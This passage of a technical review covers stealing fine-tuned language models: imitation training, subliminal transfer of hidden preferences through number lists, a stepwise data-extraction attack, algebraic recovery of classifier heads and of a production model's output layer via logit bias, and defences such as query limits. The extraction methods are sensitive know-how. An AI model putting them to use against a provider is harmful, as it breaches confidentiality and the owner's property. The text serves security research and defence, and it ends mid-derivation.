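Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, had similar success with programming. They sent coding tasks to OpenAI's models, discarded replies that failed an automatic quality check, and trained two much smaller public models on the rest. The copies outscored the models they had learned from by an average of 10.33%, which is evidence that they were useful but not that they closely reproduced the original models' behavior. The filtering may help explain the higher scores, since the copies never trained on the worst replies.

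The wording of the queries considerably affected the quality of the copies. Worked examples in the prompt generally improved them, and Li and colleagues recommend three per query. Asking the victim model to reason step by step clearly helped only with writing new code.

### Why a shared backbone changes the result

Gudibande and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's base model and tuning data were both hidden. Their copies started from a much weaker base model, which probably explains most of the failure. The researchers estimated that imitation data might be a thousandth the size of pretraining data, far too little to teach a copy everything ChatGPT had learned from the web. The copies improved steadily as the base model got larger.

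When the victim runs on a public backbone, the thief can download the backbone, which is the part those copies lacked. The thief then only has to copy the delta, which is closer to the narrow abilities that people have copied successfully. Gudibande and colleagues themselves thought that imitation could replace hand-written tuning data, given a strong enough base model. The theft of the BERT question-answering model fits this view, since even jumbled questions were enough to copy it.

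A shared backbone doesn't help a thief copy facts that only the delta contains. If a hospital group tunes a model on its private guidelines, the copy can learn a guideline only from answers that mention it or depend on it. If the thief asks about 50 diseases, the copy may discuss a 51st in the same confident tone and make up the treatment. It would have the same fault as the ChatGPT imitations, but over a much smaller range of questions.

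The 2023 results are also weak evidence about long tasks such as Composer's. Anyone trying to copy Composer could start from Kimi K2.5, but would still have to collect enough successful sessions to teach it how Composer differs from it.

### Traits in unrelated answers

A copy with the victim's backbone can also pick up behaviour that the attacker never asked about. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

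1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction added before the user's message, tells a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. A "student", which is a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the system prompt.
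5. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

In one run, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while the student mentioned them in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and customization moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by

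Δ = ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's customization had no effect on its outputs for that input. So training on any input where the outputs differ moves the student partly in the teacher's direction. If δ came from a training step that made the teacher better at some task, the student also gets slightly better at that task, even if the input had nothing to do with it.

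Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its liking for cats equals a, and its answer to a number puzzle equals a + b. Customization raises the teacher's a to 1, so the teacher answers the puzzle with 1. Training a student on that answer raises both of its weights to 0.5, because each affects the answer equally. The student then gives the right answer and has half the teacher's liking for cats. In a different model, the weights that determine the puzzle answer might not affect the liking for cats.

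The calculation covers only one small step on the teacher's full outputs, while real students take thousands of steps on sampled text. It gives the direction of the change but not the size. A LoRA student can move only in the directions that its random A matrix allows, so the overlap is positive on average but not necessarily in every run.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the system prompt acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal values. Training on the number lists the teacher wrote gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference transferred. Removing the student's vector after training eliminated more than half of the effect.

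This explanation suggests that subliminal learning is of limited use to a thief. In tests of preferences for 16 animals, a preference tended to transfer when adding its vector directly to the model could produce it. Four preferences that their vectors couldn't produce didn't transfer. One vector may be enough for a fondness for cats or a tone of voice, but it is unlikely to hold a body of medical knowledge or skill at fixing software. The experiments tested simple preferences and don't show that a thief could obtain a delta's expertise by asking for random numbers.

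### The dispute over low-rank training

Whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA matters here because LoRA is an obvious way to build a copy with little compute. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. As they raised the adapter's rank, transfer rose to a peak, at rank 8 for a preference for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and then fell. It disappeared when they retrained every weight. The same month, Blank and colleagues reported that full fine-tuning failed to pass on preferences in three models.

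Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt it was trained with. A thief could easily avoid this drop by using the same prompt in training and afterwards.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later contradicted the strongest version of that claim in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for every rank, and found that transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, with no peak in the middle. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data.

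They attribute this to regularization, which is anything that restricts how freely training can change a model. Penalizing large weight changes had the same effect as lowering the rank. A rank-256 student that had barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists acquired it strongly once they added a penalty, possibly because a tightly restricted student can't memorize each list and has to learn a simple change that fits them all, such as the teacher's preference.

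Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer at each rank. This is a fair way to find out how much transfer is possible, but a thief who didn't know about the hidden preference couldn't tune the learning rate to transfer it.

Two other results also indicate that the effect doesn't require low-rank training. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences to a small model, Pythia-160M, by full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles both text and images, raising the rank from 8 to 256 reduced the average gain in the log-probability of the preferred answer only from 3.87 to 3.42. Even the smaller gain makes that answer about 30 times as likely. Still, low-rank training seems to make the effect much easier to produce with a modest amount of data.

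### The dispute over a shared starting point

Early attempts to pass preferences between different models mostly failed, which suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same weights. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues challenged this with small models whose pretraining they could compare closely. They trained thousands of students and counted how many had a stronger preference than every control student. The controls had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

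| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

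All of these rates were well above chance, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but it makes a very large difference. A customized model and a copy built on its public backbone correspond to the top row, where nearly every student acquired the preference and the typical gain was more than 40 times the gain when both starting weights and data order differed.

Some of the transfer in these small models came from number frequencies alone. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher began a list with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so frequencies may matter less in larger models.

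Differences between models also mattered less when the student learned from probabilities. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Removing every mention of a trait from the text doesn't remove it from the probabilities, so the student could still learn directly from those the teacher gave to animal words. When Tang and colleagues removed animal words from the training objective in a related experiment, transfer fell sharply.

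### Recovering the fine-tuning data

An attacker might want the examples that trained the delta instead of the delta itself. The examples may be confidential, and the attacker could use them to train another model. Li and Wang tried to recover such examples from models tuned on pairs of instructions and responses.

When a LLaMA-2-7B model tuned on a public dataset received 10,000 of its training instructions, none of its replies exactly matched the original response. The replies averaged 0.146 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, but 152 of them scored above 0.9.

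Yet when they gave the model the correct text up to each point, it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. Much of this accuracy must be due to how predictable text is, since an untuned model also predicts many tokens correctly. But the result suggested that one wrong word early in a reply was making the rest diverge from the original. If the original answer began with a line of code and the model opened with "Here's", everything after that would differ.

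Their attack, Differentiated Data Extraction, tries other routes at the uncertain points:

1. The attacker sends an instruction and records how probable each token of the reply was.
2. Any token with a probability below 80% marks a possible wrong turn, up to a maximum of ten.
3. At each of these points, the attacker substitutes the second most likely token and lets the tuned model continue from there. An untuned base model also writes continuations for comparison.
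4. The attacker keeps two of the tuned model's versions. One is closest on average to the base model's text, in case the tuned model learned that example only weakly. The other is least like the tuned model's remaining versions, in case it learned the example very thoroughly.

The attack was tested on models tuned on either 3,000 programming examples or 3,000 mathematics examples. For comparison, a plain attack sent ordinary queries and kept the same number of replies.

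| Data and what the attacker knew | Plain queries, BLEU | Differentiated Data Extraction, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, full instructions | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Programming, 25% of the words in each instruction | 0.569 | 0.614 |
| Mathematics, full instructions | 0.390 | 0.445 |
| Mathematics, 25% of the words in each instruction | 0.227 | 0.296 |

The new method was consistently better, but plain queries alone produced most of the similarity. A stricter measure counted replies that shared at least 25 consecutive tokens with the original. With full instructions, the new method produced such replies for 79.5% of programming examples and 15.1% of mathematics examples. Neither measure proves that the model had memorized those examples, because two competent programmers who get the same detailed instructions will also write similar code.

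Keeping the backbone's identity secret would have done almost nothing to stop this attack. In a test on mathematics, the attack scored 0.465 when it compared the victim with its true backbone, LLaMA2-7B, and 0.463 when it used Gemma-7B, a different company's model.

The attacker needed to know part of each instruction or response. Two older attacks that need no such knowledge, one of which prompts a model to repeat a word forever, recovered nothing meaningful in 10,000 attempts each. This is fairly reassuring for an owner whose instructions are private, but less so for one who tuned a model on standard mathematics problems, because an attacker can guess those instructions.

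Li and Wang then asked the victim to fill in the missing parts of each instruction and trained new models on the recovered data. When the recovery started from 25% of the sentences in each instruction, the new models solved 36% of a set of programming problems and 9.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. When it started from 75%, they solved 39% and 14.4%. Their method beat plain querying by an average of 9.41% in relative terms. Li and Wang don't compare these scores with those of both the victims and the untuned backbones, so it isn't clear how much of the customization the stolen data reproduced.

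An attacker who only wants a working model can send likely instructions to the tuned model and train on its answers, which is close to ordinary imitation. Whether those answers match the owner's originals matters for confidentiality and copyright, but this attacker can also use good answers that the owner never wrote.

Every victim model was fully fine-tuned. Li and Wang left out adapters because, they argue, adapters mostly draw on knowledge the backbone already has. They say their method would work on adapters without modification, but they didn't test it. A small adapter may memorize less, so the results don't show how much a sealed LoRA module would leak.

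### Hiding the probabilities

Copying still works when a model's probabilities are hidden, but it can take many more examples. The 2023 copies of narrow abilities learned from text alone. Tang and colleagues trained student models on the teacher's probabilities, and a few hundred different texts, each reused several times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Feng and colleagues trained students only on sampled text and found that repeating a small dataset was no substitute for new examples. These last two studies used different models and methods, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that returning full probabilities could undermine a query limit.

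Li and Wang propose altering the probabilities instead of hiding them. The provider raises the most likely token's probability above the threshold that their attack uses to find uncertain points. The tokens' ranking stays the same, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answers. When the model sampled tokens at random, most settings changed its programming score by less than three percentage points.

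They measured the effect on normal use but not on the attack. The provider must also know the attacker's threshold. An attacker can also estimate the true probabilities by requesting the same next token many times. Estimating a probability near 50% to within about five percentage points takes roughly 100 queries, so covering every position in a 200-token reply would take about 20,000. That is expensive for a large dataset but affordable for a few valuable answers.

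### Query limits and detection

At one example per query, a customer who asks 20 questions a day would take 300 days to collect the 6,000 examples that were used to copy ChatGPT's factual question-answering. A company with 100 employees asking at the same rate would collect them in three days of ordinary use. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the number of queries strongly affected how well their code models performed, so a strict limit should make a copy worse. But an owner can't tell from this finding where to set the limit for a particular delta.

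Limits on individual customers also don't cover answers that customers share. Gudibande and colleagues collected a dataset of ChatGPT conversations from public websites and chat groups without querying ChatGPT. This risk is greater for a popular general assistant than for a specialized tool with a few corporate customers.

Some attacks leave a recognizable pattern. Differentiated Data Extraction sends many requests with the same opening, and estimating probabilities requires long runs of requests for a single token. Li and Wang suggest that providers could look for both patterns, but they don't measure how many attackers this would catch or how many honest customers it would flag. Ordinary imitation is harder to spot because each query can be a sensible question. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* warns that detection gets harder as attacks need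 fewer queries.

Proving a theft afterwards is difficult too. The survey describes continuing, disputed allegations that some AI developers built competitive models cheaply by training them on other companies' outputs. Part of the evidence is that some models answer like an older commercial model, or even describe themselves as that model. This suggests that they trained on its text, but it doesn't show who collected the text or how. A developer could have queried the service against its rules, or trained on conversations that other people had posted online.

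## Fine-tuning the same backbone on one's own data

A rival with suitable training examples may not need the victim model, because it can train its own adapter for the same backbone. Secrecy then helps the owner only to the extent that the rival's model is worse.

### What secrecy still withholds

Let V be the victim's score on a task, O the score a rival gets by tuning the backbone on its own data, and C the score of the best copy it can make through queries. A thief who obtained the secret weights would have V. Without them, the rival uses the better of its two alternatives, so secrecy withholds

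V − max(O, C).

In a hypothetical example, the victim's model scores 90, a rival's copy of it scores 87, and a model the rival fine-tunes on its own data scores 84. Secrecy then keeps the rival 3 points behind. A perfect defence against copying would widen the gap only to 6 points, because the rival would still have its own model. If that model scored 91, secrecy would give the victim no advantage.

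A three-point difference can still matter to customers, since a model that scores 87 makes 30% more errors than one that scores 90. All three scores also depend on budgets. O rises with the number of examples the rival has, and C rises with the number of queries it can send. A rival can also combine its own examples with queries.

### The control that copying studies need

A copy's score doesn't show how much the victim's answers contributed. To measure that, researchers need a control, in which the attacker trains the same backbone without those answers. If the copy scores 75 and the control scores 72, the victim's answers added only three points.

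Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ran this control in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their attacker, who held part of the victim's training data, trained one model on the victim's full probabilities, one on the victim's labels, and a third on the true labels without using the victim. The three models performed about equally well, and using the victim's answers didn't make training faster.

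| Share of the training data the attacker held | CIFAR-10 copy (victim 95.54%) | Points withheld | MNLI copy (victim 83.64%) | Points withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 16.3 | 77.85% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 92.09% | 3.5 | 81.94% | 1.7 |

These copies used only the data the attacker held. Querying the victim with extra data from other sources helped more when the attacker had very little data. It improved the copy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half.

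The experiment gives the attacker an advantage, because a real rival's examples would rarely match the owner's so closely. The victim models also had no LoRA adapters, so the exact gaps may differ for models that do.

StolenLoRA comes close to having a control, because its selective version trains a first copy before sending any queries. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of queries, but neither their text nor their tables give this first copy's score, so we can't tell how much of the 75.35% on bird species came from the victim. A fair control would also need more pictures, since the first copy is trained on 2,000 bird pictures and the simple version of the attack sends 10,000 to the victim.

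The CoreGuard experiments by Li and colleagues have the opposite gap. Their attacker used none of the victim's answers. Tuning raised LLaMA3-8B from 33.1% to 53.8% on mathematics and from 29.0% to 77.0% on medical questions. The untuned medical score is below chance, so some of that gain must come from learning the answer format. These results measure O well, but the main tests protected general models, so they don't provide a tuned victim's score from which to subtract O.

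Some of the language-model studies use better controls. Tang and colleagues included control students in their subliminal learning experiments. Gudibande and colleagues used untuned base models, which are a weaker control because a real rival would have tuned its model on something.

### How many examples a rival needs

The number of examples needed for fine-tuning varies a great deal by task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, including legal and medical ones, with between 50 and 5,000 examples. On some tasks, 50 examples produced most of the improvement, while on others accuracy barely moved until the training set passed some threshold, then rose sharply. Most gains levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The untuned model's score was a poor guide to how many examples a task would need.

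*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) describes a comparison similar to the contest between an owner and a rival. Iqbal and colleagues tested products that choose from a list of options and give each option a probability. These included Jev, a closed model available only as an online service, and Tev1-4B, which its vendor made by retraining a public Qwen3.5 backbone. They also trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-4B with 100, 500 and 2,500 labelled examples. The scores below are macro-F1, which counts every category equally.

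| Task | Categories | Untuned Qwen3.5-4B | Tev1-4B | Jev | Labels the adapter needed to beat Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 63.5 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 100 or fewer |
| Types of question | 6 | 88.2 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 500 to 2,500 |
| User requests (HWU64) | 64 | 86.6 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 500 to 2,500 |
| User requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 500 to 2,500 |

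With 500 labels, the adapters beat Tev1-4B on all five tasks. Their lead over Jev on CLINC150 was only 0.4 points, and it disappeared when the labels used to choose the best version of the adapter also counted toward the label budget.

Much of the performance comes from the backbone. DeBERTa, an older and smaller public model, still scored 17.2 points below Jev on CLINC150 after training on 2,500 labels.

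These results overstate how easily a rival could match a dedicated adapter. Jev and Tev1-4B are general tools that were not trained on these tasks for the comparison, while a firm's secret adapter would have been trained on the exact task. The models also chose from at most 22 options, one of which was always correct.

Sometimes a rival can match a fine-tuned model without any training examples. Iqbal and colleagues found that Tev1-4B's ten-point lead over its backbone on financial sentiment disappeared when they gave the backbone a plainer prompt. Nimble-9B, which differs from the public Qwen3.5-9B only by a LoRA adapter, scored 12 points below its backbone on the same task, so a thief who wanted a financial sentiment model would have done better to use the backbone without the adapter.

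A rival doesn't need the owner's training recipe either. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) of Baseten, a company that tunes models for customers, compared settings on four customer datasets. They found that a single learning rate came very close to the best for LoRA on models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. With 5,000 examples, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

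Going from 5,000 to 15,000 new examples still lowered the prediction error in every experiment, across two of the datasets and three model sizes. Repeating old examples was no substitute for adding new ones, because after about two passes the models began to overfit and got worse at following general instructions.

### What it costs

The computing for such a run is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 20 minutes. Even if the GPU rents for $10 an hour, the run would cost less than $4, so a rival could afford to try dozens of settings.

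Labels usually cost more. Shafran and colleagues cite an Amazon price of 4 cents a label, so 5,000 labels would cost $200. If a doctor labeled them instead, at five minutes each and an assumed $120 an hour, they would cost $50,000.

This comparison also shows when copying saves money. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at 4 cents each costs $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012, while one that needs 3,000 is cheaper at any price below 80 cents. By the same arithmetic, StolenLoRA's 10,000 queries save money if they replace a bird expert's labels, but not if they replace 4-cent labels and the provider charges 10 cents per query.

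### Which examples a rival can get

Keeping an adapter secret withholds the least from competitors when its training examples are public or easy to generate. Anyone can collect photographs of common objects or general instructions with good answers. Examples of a house style are also easy to simulate. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) trained LoRA adapters for a small Llama model on 100 to 9,000 simulated examples. A competitor that can describe the tone it wants can do the same.

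Medical, legal and industrial records are harder to get, but a rival may need fewer of them than the owner used. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) tested models that search for passages explaining the terms in a statute. When trained on 500 annotated examples, the larger model scored within one percentage point of what it achieved with the full training set, and with 1,000 it could score higher. The smaller model kept improving with more examples.

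*Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) describes a similar plateau for a model that identifies customers' needs. The model improved as the number of professionally written examples grew from 75 to 600, then stopped improving. It made little difference whether the 600 examples came from ten product categories or four.

Another hospital or law firm can obtain a few hundred expert examples, though a software start-up perhaps cannot, so whether data are scarce depends on the rival. For a rival outside the field, the victim may be the cheapest source of labels, and Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a likely case. Query limits matter most against such a rival, because C is well above O.

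Better backbones may lower this barrier. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) argues that pretraining a model for one field is becoming less worthwhile because general models already train on so much of each field's text, although some fields will remain beyond them. Li and colleagues stress those exceptions in *CoreGuard*, noting that models trained on private financial or health data have few open equivalents.

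Marosi and Antal (2026) provide some experimental evidence in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models without teaching them to reply to check, then added those replies to the training. The models reached a set level of skill with at most 7.5% of the data that a new model needed, and the better they had become at the rest of chess, the less data they needed.

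The researchers also taught the models an arbitrary rule by scrambling the labels of the correct moves. New models learned the two rules equally fast, but the experienced ones needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. If adapters behave similarly, better public backbones will greatly reduce the data needed to reproduce a general medical skill, but will do less for a rival who wants one hospital's private billing codes. Marosi and Antal trained whole models, so applying their result to adapters remains a guess.

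Feedback from a deployed product, such as the user interactions that help train Composer, is the hardest training data for a competitor to replace. A competitor can buy labels, but not a record of where another firm's customers corrected the model. It could query the finished product, but without those customers it wouldn't know which queries would show what the model learned from their feedback.

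The knowledge behind training examples can be private even when a model writes them. For the Baseten datasets, a model drafted each answer, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised the answer until it passed. Baseten had built the evaluation with the customer, so a rival can generate any number of drafts but still has to work out for itself what that customer counts as a good answer.

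### Benchmarks and the customer's own cases

People who favour sealing the delta can therefore reply that matching a benchmark score doesn't prove a model serves customers equally well, because an average can hide failures on rare cases. In the CLINC150 test, a training set of 100 examples left 50 of the 150 categories with no example. An owner with years of records will have seen far more rare cases than a rival with a few hundred purchased labels.

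Prediction error can mislead too. O'Neill and colleagues found that it ranked models well when they shared a backbone and a training method, but not across model families. Before tuning, Llama models predicted the reference answers better than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, yet the evaluators gave lower marks to the answers the Llama models wrote.

The other part of the reply is that lacking the private data still holds the attacker back. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions for TEESlice, O and C are both low. They assume that the attacker has to rely on public data, which is a reasonable assumption for a factory's fault records but a poor one for photographs of dogs.

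The measure V − max(O, C) also leaves out confidentiality. A rival that fine-tunes a backbone on its own patients' records learns nothing about the owner's patients, so a high O is no reason to publish a delta trained on confidential records.

An owner can test whether the reply holds for commercial value by tuning the public backbone on data that a rival could plausibly get, then scoring the result on real customer cases. Je and Raffel offer a first estimate that needs only 32 labelled examples, chosen from those on which the untuned model is least confident. For each example, they calculate the direction in which training would push the weights. A small training set should be enough if the directions mostly agree, but the task should need more data if they conflict. Across the 30 tasks, this method predicted how quickly accuracy would rise, with an average error of 8.6%.

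## Recovering the secret weights by algebra

An attacker who trains a copy on a model's answers gets something that behaves like the secret delta. In some designs, the attacker can also calculate the delta's weights, or weights that give the same answers on every input. Whether this is possible depends largely on how much non-linear computation lies between the secret weights and the values the attacker can see.

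### A secret head on a frozen encoder

The easiest delta to calculate is a task head on a frozen public encoder, a backbone that condenses each input into a list h of d features. The head turns these into one raw score for each possible answer:

z = Wh + b

W has one row of d weights per answer, and b has one constant per answer. Both are secret, but the attacker can compute h for any input by running the public encoder on their own computer. The attacker then sends the same input to the service and receives z. This gives one linear equation per answer, with that answer's d weights and constant as the d + 1 unknowns. For example, with one feature, an input with h = 2 might score 7 and an input with h = 5 might score 13, so the weight must be 2 and the constant 3.

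In general, d + 1 independent queries determine the whole head, however many answers it has. Queries are independent if none of their feature lists, each with a 1 appended for the constant, is a weighted sum of the others. BERT-base, a common version of BERT, has 768 features, so 769 independent queries are enough.

Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues proved in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021) that random feature lists are independent with probability 1. The attacker can therefore use ordinary inputs instead of carefully designed ones, which makes the attack hard to tell apart from normal use. In practice, the attacker sends some extra queries and takes the best fit, because rounding errors can make the exact solution unstable. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code.

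They tested it on two tasks, judging whether film reviews are favourable and MNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another. These are the results for BERT-base:

| Task | Encoder | Victim's accuracy | Queries | Copy's agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Frozen | 75% | 769 | 100% |
| Film reviews | Tuned | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| MNLI | Frozen | 43% | 1,536 | 100% |
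| MNLI | Tuned | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |

When the encoder was frozen, the copies matched their victims perfectly. A TEE around the head would not have stopped the attack, which uses only the answers that every customer receives. But the frozen victims also performed poorly. On MNLI, where guessing scores 33%, the frozen model scored only 43%, so an owner would have had good reason to tune the encoder anyway. The attack matters more when a public encoder's features are good enough to use unchanged.

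Hiding the encoder's name gives little protection, because an attacker can test every candidate encoder with the same 770 queries. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the head from 769 queries and uses it to predict the scores for the 770th. The prediction will be correct if the candidate is the right encoder and will almost certainly fail otherwise.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a method in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* that also works when the part after the encoder is non-linear. For each candidate encoder, they constructed images that look different from an ordinary photograph but produce nearly the same features in that encoder. If the service treats these images like the photograph, it probably uses that encoder. The method identified the correct encoder in most of the image services they tested and never a wrong one. They estimated that it costs at most $100 per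 candidate.

### Probabilities and labels

Many services return probabilities instead of raw scores. The conversion to probabilities is non-linear, but taking logarithms undoes most of it. For answer i and answer 1,

log pᵢ − log p₁ = (wᵢ − w₁) · h + (bᵢ − b₁)

where wᵢ is the row of W for answer i. This is again a linear equation, so d + 1 queries still suffice if the service returns every probability. The attacker learns only how each row differs from the first and can set the first row to zero. The resulting head may not have the owner's exact numbers, but it gives the same probabilities for every input, so the attacker has achieved functional equivalence.

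A bare label discloses much less. It shows only which score was highest, so the attacker gets inequalities instead of equations. To get an equation, the attacker has to find an input on which the two highest scores are equal.

With images, the attacker could in principle do this by blending two pictures that receive different labels and repeatedly halving the interval between them until the label is about to flip. At that point the two labels' scores tie, so (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0. For a classifier with two answers and 768 features, 768 independent ties would determine the boundary between the answers. At 20 queries per tie, that would take 15,360 queries, about 20 times as many as with raw scores. Pixel rounding would limit the precision, and sentences can't be blended in this way.

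Services can also round their probabilities or add noise. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect this to work against their attack but did not test it.

### Tuning the encoder

The equations rely on the attacker knowing h. Once the owner tunes the encoder, the public version gives features h₀ that differ from the victim's by some amount e, so the real relationship is

z = W(h₀ + e) + b.

The attacker can't see e, which varies non-linearly with the input, so fitting a head to h₀ gives wrong weights. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that agreement fell steadily as they raised the encoder's learning rate.

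The head calculated from the film reviews with 1,821 queries still matched the victim model's answers 83% of the time. The attack by Krishna and colleagues, which trains a copy on the victim's answers, scored about ten percentage points higher but used 67,349 queries. The calculation largely failed on MNLI.

An attacker can also combine the two methods by training a copy of the encoder on the victim's answers, then using the same answers to solve for a new head on top of it. When the number of queries was 10% of the size of the victim's training set, the combination was more accurate than training alone in nearly all of 18 tests, but by at most three points. With only 2d queries, the trained encoder was usually too inaccurate for the second step to help.

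These victims had fully retrained encoders. LoRA adapters inside the encoder would invalidate the equations for the same reason, although an adapter that changes the encoder only slightly might leave h₀ close enough to h for a useful approximation. An owner who wants to protect a head should therefore make some secret changes deeper in the network, or return only labels.

### The output layer of a production model

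A language model also ends in a linear layer, which turns hidden values into one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this layer from commercial models whose weights were entirely secret. They had no public encoder to compute h, so they used the layer's shape instead.

Suppose a model computes 100,000 scores from 2,048 hidden values. Every list of scores is then a combination of the same 2,048 patterns, one for each column of W. Once the attacker has collected 2,048 independent lists, every new list is a combination of those, so the attacker can find the model's hidden width by counting the independent lists. Singular value decomposition then gives the attacker WG, where G is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix that remains unknown because the attacker can't tell which coordinates the model uses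 for its hidden values.

The services didn't return complete lists of scores. They did return the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and they let customers add a constant, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias B to token i, which would bring it into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. If their reported log-probabilities were yᵢ and y_R, then

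zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each query revealed four new scores in this way. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on its models, and the company confirmed the widths they found.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
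| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. Possible defences included removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker could still adjust the logit bias until a different token ranked first. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

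A public backbone largely removes the uncertainty about G. If the owner has tuned only the output layer, the attacker can compute the hidden values and solve for that layer as they would for any other head. For a model with 4,096 hidden values, this takes about 4,096 prompts.

If the owner has instead put adapters deeper in the network and left the output layer unchanged, W is public. An attacker with enough scores can then solve z = Wh for h, the tuned model's final hidden values. This gives the attacker thousands of numbers per token for training a copy, but not the adapters themselves. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because of the non-linear steps between layers.

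### A low-rank delta at the edge of the TEE

Those non-linear steps don't protect an adapter if the attacker can see its inputs and outputs. In PKUS, Cai and colleagues' server system, the GPU sends a list x to the TEE and gets BAx back unmasked. Suppose the adapter has rank 16 and belongs to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

Every output is a combination of B's 16 columns. An attacker can therefore use the outputs from 16 generic inputs (ones with no special relationship to the adapter) to recover the adapter's column space, the full set of directions in which it can change the layer's output. A 17th output adds no new direction, so the attacker learns that the rank is 16. If the TEE returned W₀x + BAx instead, the attacker would only have to subtract the public part, W₀x. *Origin Tracer* (2025), a method for detecting which base model a tuned model came from, similarly subtracts the base model's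 intermediate values and measures the rank of the difference.

It might seem that 32 inputs would give the attacker the whole adapter, since it holds 131,072 numbers and each output has 4,096. They don't, because the numbers in an output are not independent. Once the attacker knows the column space, it can write

BA = UC

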